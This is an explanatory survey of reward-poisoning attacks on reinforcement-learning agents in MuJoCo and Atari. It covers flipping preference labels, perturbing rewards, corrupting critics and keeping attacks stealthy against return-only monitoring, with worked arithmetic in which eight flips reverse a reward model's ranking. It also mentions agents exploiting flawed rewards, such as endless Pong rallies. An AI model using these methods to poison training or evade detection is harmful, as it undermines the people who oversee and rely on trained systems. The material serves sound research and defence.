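# Corrupting learned rewards in reinforcement learning: how it steers MuJoCo and Atari agents, and how far the evidence shows unsafe behaviour

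## How does an agent learn from a reward model, and where can that feedback be corrupted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers and programs that play video games. Sometimes the reward is easy to specify, as in an Atari game, which keeps its own score. For many other tasks nobody knows how to specify it, so a popular approach is to learn the reward from people. Annotators watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the network's scores.

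Anyone who can tamper with the feedback an agent learns from can change what it learns to pursue. Researchers call deliberate tampering reward poisoning, and they have tested it on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on Atari games, among other tasks. Their experiments do not all measure the same thing. A corrupted reward model may score a dangerous manoeuvre above a safe one, but that does not show that an agent trained on it will perform badly. Poor performance does not show unsafe behaviour either, because the agent may simply be standing still harmlessly.

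### States, actions, rewards and the critic

A reinforcement-learning task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. In Hopper, for example, a MuJoCo task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the state lists the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and the action is the set of torques its motors apply. The transition function is the simulator's physics, which computes the next state from the current state and action. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

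A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over an episode, one complete run of the task. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the return from step t is r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

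Most of the algorithms in this literature also train a critic, a learned estimate of the future return from a state or an action. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a preference-based method for simulated robots, uses Soft Actor-Critic, whose critic is a neural network Q(s, a). For each stored step, the algorithm computes a target equal to the reward for that step plus the discounted value that the critic currently assigns to the next state, with a small extra term that encourages exploration. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. It also shifts the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly.

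A false reward also distorts the critic's value estimates for earlier states, even when the critic's update rule works as designed. Suppose the true reward at some step is 1, the critic values the next state at 10, and γ is 0.99. The critic's target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If an attacker changes that reward to −9, the target falls to 0.9. The target for the previous state includes the critic's estimate for this one, so the previous state's value falls too, and the error moves back along the trajectory, shrinking by a factor of γ at each step.

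### The loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning puts a reward model where the environment's own reward would be. Much of the field still uses the training loop that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, built at OpenAI and DeepMind:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the software keeps segments of its trajectories as clips one to two seconds long.
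2. A person sees two clips side by side and marks one as better, marks them as equally good, or declares them impossible to compare. The software discards the incomparable pairs and stores the rest as preference labels.
3. The reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, fits all the labels so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to maximise the sum of predicted rewards. The changed policy behaves differently, which yields new clips, and the loop goes round again.

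The agent sees nothing of the environment's true reward. In practice the steps run at the same time, each feeding the next.

The method needs very few labels. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for the MuJoCo tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game, and contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds. At two seconds a clip, the 700 pairs of MuJoCo clips come to at most 47 minutes of footage. With this feedback, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all the MuJoCo tasks, but the Atari results were more mixed. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. Having so few labels also makes them worth attacking, because each one affects the reward for many steps that no person ever sees.

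The choice of clips can also affect how much influence a false label has. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors in parallel, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and sent annotators the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it hurt performance in some tasks. When it works as intended, annotators label the pairs the model is least certain about, where existing labels do little to counteract a false answer.

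Later versions of the method use the same loop. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 follow-up on the same games, the clips were 25 agent steps long, about 1.7 seconds, and the reward model looked only at the screen and ignored the agent's action. The training set held a few thousand pairs, small enough that the researchers added noise and other safeguards to stop the network from memorising it. Lee and colleagues had their agent explore first without human feedback, on a reward that the algorithm computes for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the early clips show varied behaviour rather than random twitching. They also made a change that matters more for an attacker. The agent stores all its experience in a replay buffer, and the algorithm recomputes the rewards on the entire buffer whenever the reward model changes. A batch of bad labels therefore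 alters the rewards on old experience as well as new, including experience from before the attack began. A corrected reward model would repair the old rewards in the same way.

According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most preference-based methods still follow the 2017 framework closely, adding only techniques that save labels or improve the policy's training. But the source of the labels has started to change. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, labels the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. It compares scenes from the arm's attempts in pairs or longer lists, and the reward model and policy then train in alternation as before. This removes the risk of bribed annotators, but an attacker who controls the labelling model can set every label.

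### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every option x a score R(x) and supposes that people pick the higher-scoring option more often, though not always. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, state it as

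Pr(y preferred to x) = exp R(y) / (exp R(x) + exp R(y))

where exp is the exponential function. For a clip of behaviour, R is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps in the clip.

The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a chance of e / (1 + e), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference in points predicts each player's chance of winning. Adding the same constant to every reward would fit the labels equally well, so they shift and scale the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread before the policy trains on them.

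Fitting the model means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Let o be 1 if the annotator preferred y, 0 if the annotator preferred x, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is the sum over all labelled pairs of

−[(1 − o) log Pr(x preferred to y) + o log Pr(y preferred to x)]

Suppose the model scores y above x by a gap of 1. An honest label for y adds 0.31 to the loss, and a flipped label for x adds 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability of y minus o, so the honest label widens the gap with strength 0.27, while the flipped label narrows it with strength 0.73, nearly three times as strongly. At a gap of 3, the ratio is about twenty to one. The more confident the model is, the more strongly a contrary label changes the gap, which is one reason a small number of flips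 can matter.

Suppose annotators compared the same two clips, x and y, 100 times and chose y 73 times. The best-fitting reward gap is then about 1 in favour of y. If an attacker flips 24 of those 73 labels, y has 49 votes and x has 51, so the fitted model ranks x first. In real datasets, most pairs appear only once and the network generalises from each clip to similar ones, so the number of flips needed to reverse a ranking depends on the data, and only experiments can establish it.

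### Where corruption can enter

Preference labels are the most exposed part of the loop, because strangers supply them. Wu and colleagues describe attackers who sign up as annotators on a crowdsourcing site, bribe existing annotators, or infect annotators' devices with malware that submits answers for them. The attacker can flip the answer to a comparison but cannot change the clips, which the system's owner chooses. The attacker tries either to promote chosen trajectories, so that the reward model ranks them above others, or to demote them. The study covers MuJoCo, Atari, product recommendations and text for a language model. Its algorithms search for the few comparisons where flipping the label would change the target's score most.

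An attacker can also leave the labels alone and change the **reward value** before it reaches the learner. At step t the environment produces a reward r(t), the attacker adds a perturbation Δ(t), and the agent records the sum as if it were genuine. Xu and colleagues point out that if the attacker draws the false reward from a fixed rule over states and actions, the agent in effect trains on a different task, with the same body and physics but another reward. They call this task an adversarial MDP. An efficient algorithm will find a near-optimal policy for it, and the attacker relies on this to predict the outcome without knowing the algorithm.

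A reward model that has learned from flipped labels changes the agent's task, as altering the rewards directly does. But someone who alters rewards directly chooses the false reward rule, whereas someone who flips labels gets whatever rule the network generalises to. Xu and colleagues corrupt rewards that come from the environment, in MuJoCo and in simpler control problems, not from a reward model trained on preferences. Their results therefore show what a false reward can do to an agent, but not whether flipped labels can produce an equally false reward.

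**Stored rewards** can be corrupted in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past steps and never acts during training. Anyone with write access to the log can edit its rewards. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) studies an attacker who tries to force the learner into a particular policy with the smallest possible edits, and changing only the rewards is enough. That work covered a small tabular learner and a classical linear controller. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) attacked deep neural networks in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their "policy contrast attack" finds good and bad policies that the dataset covers, then edits rewards so that the good ones look bad and the bad ones look good. It worked against the leading offline algorithms of the time.

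**The critic** is the hardest target to isolate, because every attack on rewards also corrupts it indirectly. According to *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020), a poisoned learner usually ends up with a value network that does not fit the true value of its policy, because the learner never observes the real trajectories. The paper's "adversarial critic" is a separate value network that the attacker trains privately on the real trajectories to guide the poisoning. Corrupting the learner's critic directly means changing its parameters, not only its training data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) makes this distinction between model poisoning and data poisoning, and treats an attacker who can reach only the data as more realistic.

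Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, directly corrupted a critic, in this case a table of estimated returns with one entry for each state and action. The algorithm picks the action with the highest entry. By briefly disturbing the power supply or clock of the microcontroller that ran the algorithm, they could write false values into the table. In a simulated traffic-light controller, a single infinite value raised the accumulated waiting time of vehicles 148-fold while corrupting under 4% of the table. An infinite value persists because each update averages the old entry with a new estimate, and the average of infinity and a finite number is infinity. The attack requires physical access, and in the experiments the device's own software emitted a signal that timed each disturbance, which an unmodified device would not do.

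When agents learn as a team by sharing parameters, a malicious member can send the others bad ones. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) analyses agents that exchange critic parameters with their neighbours and average them until they agree. One malicious agent skips the averaging and keeps sending its own parameters. The paper proves that, with a single attacker and linear value functions, all the other critics converge to the attacker's, and the other agents end up optimising the attacker's objective instead of the team's.

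*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) is the closest study on MuJoCo tasks. In federated training, several agents learn the same task separately and send their models to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. The malicious agent keeps two critics. It trains a private one on true rewards and uses it to find the change to its rewards that would do most harm within a fixed limit. It trains a public one on the changed rewards and sends it to the server to be averaged with the others. The tasks included Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Where the agents used PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, one attacker among three or four agents brought the server's mean episode reward well below that of a clean system, while random changes to the rewards had little effect.

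An attacker who makes up a quarter or a third of the participants is strong, and lower reward measures performance, not danger. Even here, Ma and colleagues poisoned the critic through its rewards rather than by editing its weights directly. None of these three experiments or proofs on critics involves an agent that learns from preference labels. Direct critic corruption is therefore possible but untested for preference-trained agents in MuJoCo and Atari, where the evidence concerns labels and rewards.

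### Knowledge, budget and stealth

How alarming an attack is depends on what the attacker has to know. A white-box attacker knows the inside of the system, while a black-box attacker does not. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction separately to the model and the data. In the white-box settings, the attacker knows the architecture of the reward network (model) or every comparison in the dataset (data). In the black-box data setting, the attacker can see and change only a subset of the comparisons, as someone who controls a few annotators could. Even the best-informed attacker in their study does not know the network's random starting weights.

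Other work assumes an attacker with much more or much less knowledge. The attacker in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) knows the whole MDP and can compute the smallest change to the reward function, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes a chosen target policy the single best one. Xu and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm, and knows only the environment's sets of possible states and actions. It sees one state, action and reward at a time, and has too little memory to learn from them. An attack that succeeds under these limits is better evidence about ordinary deployments than one that needs the full MDP.

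The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. For labels, it is a maximum number of flips, B. For rewards, Xu and colleagues track the number of training steps corrupted and the largest change at any single step, and in their experiments they also limit the total change within an episode. Limiting the number of corrupted steps does little unless the size of each change is also limited. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) considers an attacker who, with some small probability ε, replaces each reward with a draw from any distribution, and shows that ordinary Q-learning can then settle on values arbitrarily far from the true ones. For example, if the true reward is 1 and the attacker swaps in −1,000 one time in a hundred, the average reward falls to about −9.

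Corruption percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. Corrupting one per cent of 700 preference labels takes seven clicks by an annotator, whereas corrupting one per cent of the rewards in a million-step training run means altering 10,000 rewards, which requires ongoing access to the training process.

An attack is stealthy if it goes unnoticed. Wu and colleagues measure this after the attack by testing whether the poisoned reward model still predicts held-out preferences about as well as a clean one. They argue that even a drop of more than ten percentage points might arouse little suspicion, because people disagree about preferences anyway and there is no correct answer to check a suspicious label against. This test can miss a targeted attack. If the trajectories the attacker cares about appear in five of 1,000 test pairs, the model can get all five wrong and lose only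 half a percentage point of accuracy.

### Noise, bad specifications and doctored observations

Even without an attacker, annotators mislabel clips when they tire or misread them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as perfect synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Honest errors like these are scattered more or less at random, whereas an attacker can place the same number of wrong labels where they do the most damage.

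The 10% assumption softens hostile labels as a side effect. It keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5%, so a flipped label that contradicts a very confident model has only a weak effect on it. At a predicted reward gap of 3, the assumption reduces the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap from 0.95 to about 0.44. Flipped labels keep most of their effect where the model is unsure.

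A badly specified reward can produce behaviour that looks like sabotage even when nobody has corrupted the feedback. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Lee and colleagues use the term reward exploitation for cases where an agent reaches a high return by means its designers never intended. Odd behaviour in an agent trained on corrupted feedback is therefore weak evidence by itself that the corruption caused it, and an experiment needs a run of the same agent on uncorrupted feedback for comparison.

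Many attacks on reinforcement learning leave the reward alone and alter what the agent sees. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts published attacks by whether they disturb states, actions, rewards or the model itself, and finds that most target states, including the agent's observations, and relatively few target rewards. Typically, the agent has already learned a sound policy, and small changes to its input at run time make it choose badly until the changes are removed. One such method, in *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, alters the observation so that the critic undervalues a promising state, but leaves the critic's weights unchanged. An agent that learned from a poisoned reward has the fault in its weights, so it behaves badly even on clean inputs.

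## What counts as an unsafe trajectory in MuJoCo and Atari, and how is the effect measured?

The standard MuJoCo and Atari tasks do not define unsafe behaviour. Each one rewards the agent for doing the task, and most contain little that an agent could harm. Hopper, for instance, contains only a floor and the robot. To show that corrupted feedback made an agent unsafe, researchers therefore have to add a safety rule, such as a ban on falling, a speed limit or a forbidden zone, and count how often the agent breaks it. An unsafe trajectory is one that breaks such a rule, whatever return it earns.

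Most studies of reward poisoning measure something other than unsafe trajectories, usually how a reward model ranks clips or how much return the agent collects. How well these measures indicate danger depends on what the tasks reward.

### What the test tasks reward

The rules of Hopper come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a reference page by the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard versions of these tasks. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and moves in a flat, two-dimensional world. At each step the agent sets the torque on three joints, each a number between −1 and 1. The reward for the step has three terms:

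- The healthy reward is 1 for every step on which the robot counts as healthy, which mostly means that it has not fallen.
- The forward reward is the robot's forward speed, the distance its torso moved during the step divided by the step's length of 0.008 seconds. It is negative if the robot moves backwards.
- The control cost, which the simulator subtracts, is 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques.

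The episode ends early if the torso, which starts about 1.25 metres high, drops to 0.7 metres or lower, or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more. It also ends early if any other number describing the robot's state reaches 100 or −100. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps (eight seconds of simulated time).

A fall isn't penalised directly, but the robot stops collecting reward. The agent also has little incentive to move gently. Running every motor at full torque for a whole episode adds a control cost of only 3 points, and the reward doesn't depend on how hard the foot hits the floor. The Farama Foundation lists a return of 3,800 as the threshold for a good policy, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second over a full episode.

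In Hopper, a fall ends the episode, so adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Suppose corrupted feedback leads a reward model to give −1 at every step. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps collects −1,000, and one that falls after 20 steps collects −20, so an agent that maximises its return learns to fall as fast as it can. Preference labels don't determine the constant, so a careless choice could produce the same behaviour without an attacker. In a task that always runs for the same number of steps, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

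The other seven tasks work as follows:

| Task | What the agent controls | What earns or loses reward | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | A two-legged robot | The same three terms as Hopper, with the same weights | Torso height outside 0.8 to 2 metres, or a tilt of 1 radian (57 degrees) or more |
| HalfCheetah | A two-legged running robot with six motors | Forward speed, minus 0.1 times the squared torques | Nothing |
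| Swimmer | A chain of three links in a pool | Forward speed, minus 0.0001 times the squared torques | Nothing |
| Reacher | An arm with two joints | Minus the distance from fingertip to target, minus 0.1 times the squared torques | Nothing |
| Pong | A paddle | A point gained when the ball passes the opponent, a point lost when it passes the agent | One side reaching 21 points |
| Breakout | A paddle below a wall of bricks | Points for breaking bricks | Losing every life |
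| Qbert | A character on a pyramid of cubes | Points for recolouring cubes, defeating enemies and completing levels | Losing every life |

Only Hopper and Walker2d have a rule about falling, and the rule is a design choice. Under the Farama Foundation's default settings for Walker2d, a robot can lean by half a radian and continue, while the same lean ends a Hopper episode. HalfCheetah has no such rule, and the reward in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* doesn't depend on posture, so a robot that flips over and scrapes along on its back gets the same reward as one on its feet if it covers the same ground with the same torques. Swimmer also rewards speed and never ends early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer*. A Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, and its return can't rise above zero because both reward terms in the Farama Foundation's *Reacher* are penalties.

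Danger has even less meaning on Atari. The worst that can happen to a Pong agent is that it misses the ball and loses a point. Qbert does have hazards, and the Farama Foundation's *Qbert* describes the goal as recolouring the pyramid while avoiding the creatures on it. The emulator reports remaining lives separately from the reward, as the Farama Foundation illustrates with Breakout. Lost lives are the closest thing these games have to a count of safety violations, but an agent that loses lives is only playing badly. Atari results can show that corrupted feedback changes the behaviour of agents that take images as input, but they can't show much about physical harm.

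### Why a low return is not the same as danger

Two Hopper runs can both earn about 1,000 while behaving very differently. One robot balances on the spot for all 1,000 steps and collects only the healthy reward. The other runs at 2.8 metres per second, earns 3.8 per step, and falls after 263 steps, about two seconds into the episode. A third robot that runs at the same speed but falls at step 900 earns about 3,400. The harmless robot therefore gets about the same return as the one that fell early, and much less than the one that fell late.

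Episode length, which is easy to report, would separate these runs, since the robot that stood still lasted 1,000 steps and the others did not. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, though, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length can't distinguish a reckless run from a good one.

A drop in return is still good evidence that an attack damaged the agent's performance, provided the researchers score both the clean and the poisoned run with the environment's own reward. A return computed with the poisoned reward model shows only how well the agent pursued the corrupted goal, so a successful attack would make it high. Even a properly measured drop doesn't show whether the robot froze, wandered off or crashed.

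Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, make a similar argument from the attacker's side. In their example, a robot collects coins in an area that contains a bomb. An attacker who tries to minimise the robot's return will drive it away from the coins but may never make it hit the bomb. They conclude that rewards are too generic to capture complex safety requirements, and that an attacker who wants a specific unsafe act should target it directly.

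The argument works when the task reward leaves out the harmful event, as the coin reward leaves out the bomb. If the designers had included a large penalty for touching the bomb, minimising the return would lead the robot to it. The MuJoCo rewards are closer to the coin reward. Hopper loses some future reward when it falls, but it gets no extra penalty for hitting the ground hard.

The experiments in *RAT* don't test this argument directly. They attack simulated robot arms by altering the policy's observations, not its rewards. The attacker first learns a target behaviour from preference labels, using the method of Lee and colleagues, with a program supplying the labels in place of people. It then disturbs the observations so that the arm imitates that behaviour. Bai and colleagues compare this attack with two earlier ones that were originally designed to minimise the victim's return, but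 they retrained both to pursue the target behaviour. The comparison therefore includes only different ways of reaching a target, with no attack that simply minimises return.

In one set of eight tasks, the attacker tried to make the arm carry an object to a place far from the intended one. An attempt succeeded if the object ended up within five centimetres of the attacker's chosen spot. The new attack succeeded in 72.5% to 97.5% of attempts, depending on the task, while random disturbances never succeeded. In another set, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. This is strong evidence of control over the arm, but closing a window is not unsafe. Bai and colleagues also made a MuJoCo cheetah run backwards and a walker stand on one foot, and showed the motion in pictures without scoring it. Running backwards earns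 a negative forward reward, so it would greatly reduce the return even though it is no more dangerous than running forwards.

### Ranking a target, and copying one

Studies of label flipping can stop at the reward model, without training an agent on it. Wu and colleagues define the success of a promotion attack as the probability that

R(c) ≥ R(x)

where R is the score from the poisoned reward model, c is the target clip, and x is a clip drawn from the same source as the training data. A success rate of 90% means that the target scores at least as high as nine clips in ten. For demotion attacks, the attacker wants the probability to be low. The target is deliberately a hard one: for promotion, it is the clip that a reward model trained on clean labels scores lowest, and for demotion the one it scores highest.

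The success rate measures what the attacker changed, and it takes little compute because it doesn't require training an agent. But a high success rate doesn't mean that the reward model has learned to prefer danger. The MuJoCo clips in the study are 30 steps long and come from a policy that acts at random, and the simulator's own reward determines which clip in each pair is preferred. At Hopper's standard step length, 30 steps last about a quarter of a second, long enough for a robot to start falling but not for much else. The lowest-scoring clip shows the robot doing badly at the task, but nobody checked whether its behaviour was hazardous. Wu and colleagues give dangerous driving as an example of what an attacker might promote, but their control experiments don't include a target chosen for danger. A later study could use a clip in which the robot falls as the target.

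A high ranking also doesn't determine what an agent trained on the model will do. The ranking only compares the target with other clips in the dataset, while the agent searches all the behaviour it can produce and may find something the model scores higher than the target. The agent will also reach states, such as running at full speed, that rarely appear in clips of random flailing, and the model's scores for those states are unreliable.

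When an attacker has a complete target policy, researchers can measure how closely the trained agent copies it. On Atari, where the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, they can count the share of states in which it picks the target's action. In MuJoCo, they can average the distance between the agent's torques and the target's. Bai and colleagues train their attacker to minimise a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution over actions differs from another.

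If the agent's distance from the target policy is small, the attacker controls the agent, but whether that is dangerous depends on the target policy. An attack that made Hopper stay still, as its target policy required, would score perfectly even though the robot would be harmless. Small distances can also mislead, because a robot balancing on one leg may fall after a single wrong torque, while a swimmer can make many wrong movements without consequence.

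Distance from the agent's normal actions is no better as a sign of harm. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the observations of a small wheeled robot as it drove around an indoor track. One attack tried to make the robot's actions as different as possible from its normal ones, and it pushed the robot off the track in 4 of 10 runs. Another steered the robot towards states unlike those in recordings of safe driving, and pushed it off in 17 of 19. Both attacks relied on a substitute model because the attackers had no access to the robot's real controller. When the attackers could use the real controller's gradients, both attacks succeeded in all five of their runs. In these tests, aiming for a large change in actions was a poor way to cause harm only when the attacker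 lacked access to the real controller.

### Counting violations separately

Safe reinforcement learning, a branch of the field that trains agents under explicit limits, keeps two totals for each episode. Alongside its reward r, every step has a cost c, which is zero unless the agent breaks a safety rule. The agent looks for a policy π that will

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected sum of discounted rewards, J_c is the expected sum of discounted costs, and d is the amount of cost that the designers will tolerate. Researchers usually report the plain, undiscounted total of the costs, the safety cost. Since it doesn't depend on the reward, an attack can change one without the other, and an experiment can detect this.

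Several benchmarks supply such costs. Safety-Gymnasium, which runs on MuJoCo, is the closest to the tasks above. It includes navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, and versions of Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer that add a cost whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. Because the original rewards increase with speed, an agent in these versions can raise its return by exceeding the limit, so they are well suited to testing whether corrupted feedback leads to reckless behaviour.

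Bullet-Safety-Gym uses a different physics simulator and includes cars and drones. In its Circle tasks, as Fan and colleagues use them, each step outside a boundary six units from the centre adds 1 to the safety cost. In its Run tasks, a step adds 1 if the vehicle is more than two units from the middle of a corridor, exceeds a speed of 1.5, or both. The safety cost of an episode is therefore the number of steps with a violation. In their experiments with MetaDrive, a driving simulator, each step above 10 km/h also adds 1.

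A cost covers only what its designers thought to include. On that MetaDrive task, collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost, so a car can crash at 9 km/h and still have a total cost of zero. The crash appears only in a separate log that Fan and colleagues keep. The cost also ignores how severe each unsafe step is, so a car at 11 km/h and a car at 60 km/h both score 1.

Total cost can even fall as an attack gets stronger. On DroneCircle, a task in which a drone flies in circles inside a boundary, Fan and colleagues increased the disturbance from 0.01 to 0.20. The drone's average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Shorter episodes leave fewer steps on which to break the rules, and at the larger disturbances the total cost per episode fell. Fan and colleagues recommend dividing the total cost by the total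 number of steps and reporting how often episodes end early. For the wheeled robot on the track, they counted every step remaining in the episode after the robot left the track as a violation. Either method would work for Hopper, where a fall also ends the episode.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) judges attacks by cost and return separately. Several agents cooperate under shared safety limits, and the attacker disturbs what some of them observe without changing any rewards. An attack is effective if it raises the team's safety cost, and stealthy if the team's return falls by no more than a set tolerance. The reasoning is that operators often watch for unusual changes in reward, so they miss an attack that leaves the reward alone. The study reports that its attack raised costs more than earlier attacks did while preserving the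 reward.

The definition of effectiveness is generous because it counts any increase in cost, even one that leaves the cost under the permitted limit. A stricter test would require the attack to push the team over the limit. Stealth also means something different here than it does for label flipping, where Wu and colleagues check whether the poisoned reward model still predicts held-out preferences. An attack could pass that check and still cause an obvious collapse in return once an agent trains on the model.

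### When return looks fine and the cost does not

Fan and colleagues found their largest gap between return and safety on DroneRun, in which a simulated drone flies along a corridor under a speed limit for at most 300 steps. After the drone's controller had finished safe-RL training, they added small disturbances to its observations at each step and left its rewards unchanged. The result shows how the choice of measure can hide a problem, but it is not evidence of what reward poisoning does.

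With disturbances of at most 0.05 on each reading, the drone's mean return was 829.0 and its mean safety cost was 8.68, meaning it broke a rule on about nine steps per episode. With disturbances of up to 0.20, its mean return rose to 963.9 and its mean safety cost rose to 256.14, meaning it broke a rule on about 256 of at most 300 steps.

Every attack lowered the drone's mean return, which was 1,137 with a cost of zero when the same controller flew without any disturbance. The return fell by 27% under the weak attack and 15% under the strong one, so an operator who watched only the return might well have taken the strong attack, which was more dangerous, for the milder one.

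The DroneRun result is partly due to a fragile controller, not only to the attack's design. At the two smaller disturbance sizes, random noise of the same size caused more violations than the attack did. Fan and colleagues also used only one trained controller per task in this comparison, so the figures may not hold for other controllers trained the same way.

MetaDrive is a better example of return staying level. The undisturbed car had a mean return of 256.5, and under three sizes of disturbance its return was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7, a drop of less than 4% at worst. Its cost rose from 0.01 to between 7.73 and 11.93, which a monitor that tracked only return would probably have missed. The harm was small, since 12 steps over a 10 km/h limit is about 1% of a full 1,001-step episode.

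### What a test of unsafe behaviour would have to report

Nothing about corrupted rewards makes safety cost harder to measure than it is for disturbed observations. A researcher could poison the feedback for one of the speed-limited MuJoCo tasks, train an agent on it, and count the violations. To show that the corruption made the agent unsafe, the study would have to report:

- what the attacker changed and how much of it, next to two comparison runs, one on clean feedback and one with the same amount of random corruption;
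- the trained agent's return under the environment's own reward, and not only the reward model's ranking of clips;
- a safety cost that the researchers defined before the attack, as a total and as a rate per step;
- how long the episodes lasted and how they ended, including falls and collisions that carry no cost;
- results from several independently trained agents, since one fragile agent can produce a large effect by itself;
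- for an attack with a specific goal, how often the agent did the harmful thing the attacker wanted, and for a backdoor, all these figures both with and without the trigger.

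## How can a few flipped comparisons change what a reward model prefers?

A reward model learns how to score a particular kind of behaviour from the comparisons that include it, and there may be only a few of them. An attacker who flips those few can reverse the score without changing the rest of the dataset. Wu and colleagues built attacks on this principle and tested them on MuJoCo and Atari clips. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on label flipping in control tasks.

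### Eight labels in a thousand

Take a dataset of 1,000 comparisons in which only 10 include a trajectory like the target, the one the attacker wants to promote. Honest annotators preferred the other trajectory in 9 of those 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, here ln(1/9), or about −2.2. Each flip turns a loss into a win:

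| Labels flipped | Target wins | Target loses | Fitted score gap | Predicted chance that people choose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | −0.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | +0.8 | 70% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | +2.2 | 90% |

The target is level after four flips and ahead after five. Eight flips, 0.8% of the dataset, move the gap from −2.2 to +2.2. The first flip moves it by 0.8 and the fifth by only 0.4, because the model is less confident by then.

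Annotators would almost never do this by accident. Eight random flips among 1,000 labels would usually miss all ten comparisons that matter. Even if annotators got 10% of all labels wrong at random, the target would win about 18% of its comparisons instead of 10%, and its gap would still be −1.5. Random errors would eliminate the gap only if half the labels were wrong.

Test accuracy barely changes. If the clean model is right on 900 of 1,000 fresh comparisons with the same mix, including 9 of the 10 that involve the target, the poisoned model is right on 892, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.2%.

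This arithmetic treats the ten target-like trajectories as identical. It also assumes that the trajectories they were compared with keep their scores, which is reasonable if hundreds of other comparisons determine those scores. A real neural network gives similar inputs similar scores rather than sorting clips into distinct kinds. The attacker therefore has to work out which comparisons affect the target's score, and that depends on both the data and the network.

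### A problem with two levels

To promote a single target clip c, the attacker has to

choose flips δ to maximise Pr[ R_θ(c) ≥ R_θ(x) ],

where x is a clip drawn at random, θ is the set of weights that training on the flipped labels produces, and δ contains at most B flips. In a demotion attack, the attacker minimises the same probability. Wu and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants a competitor's product to sink in a recommendation system.

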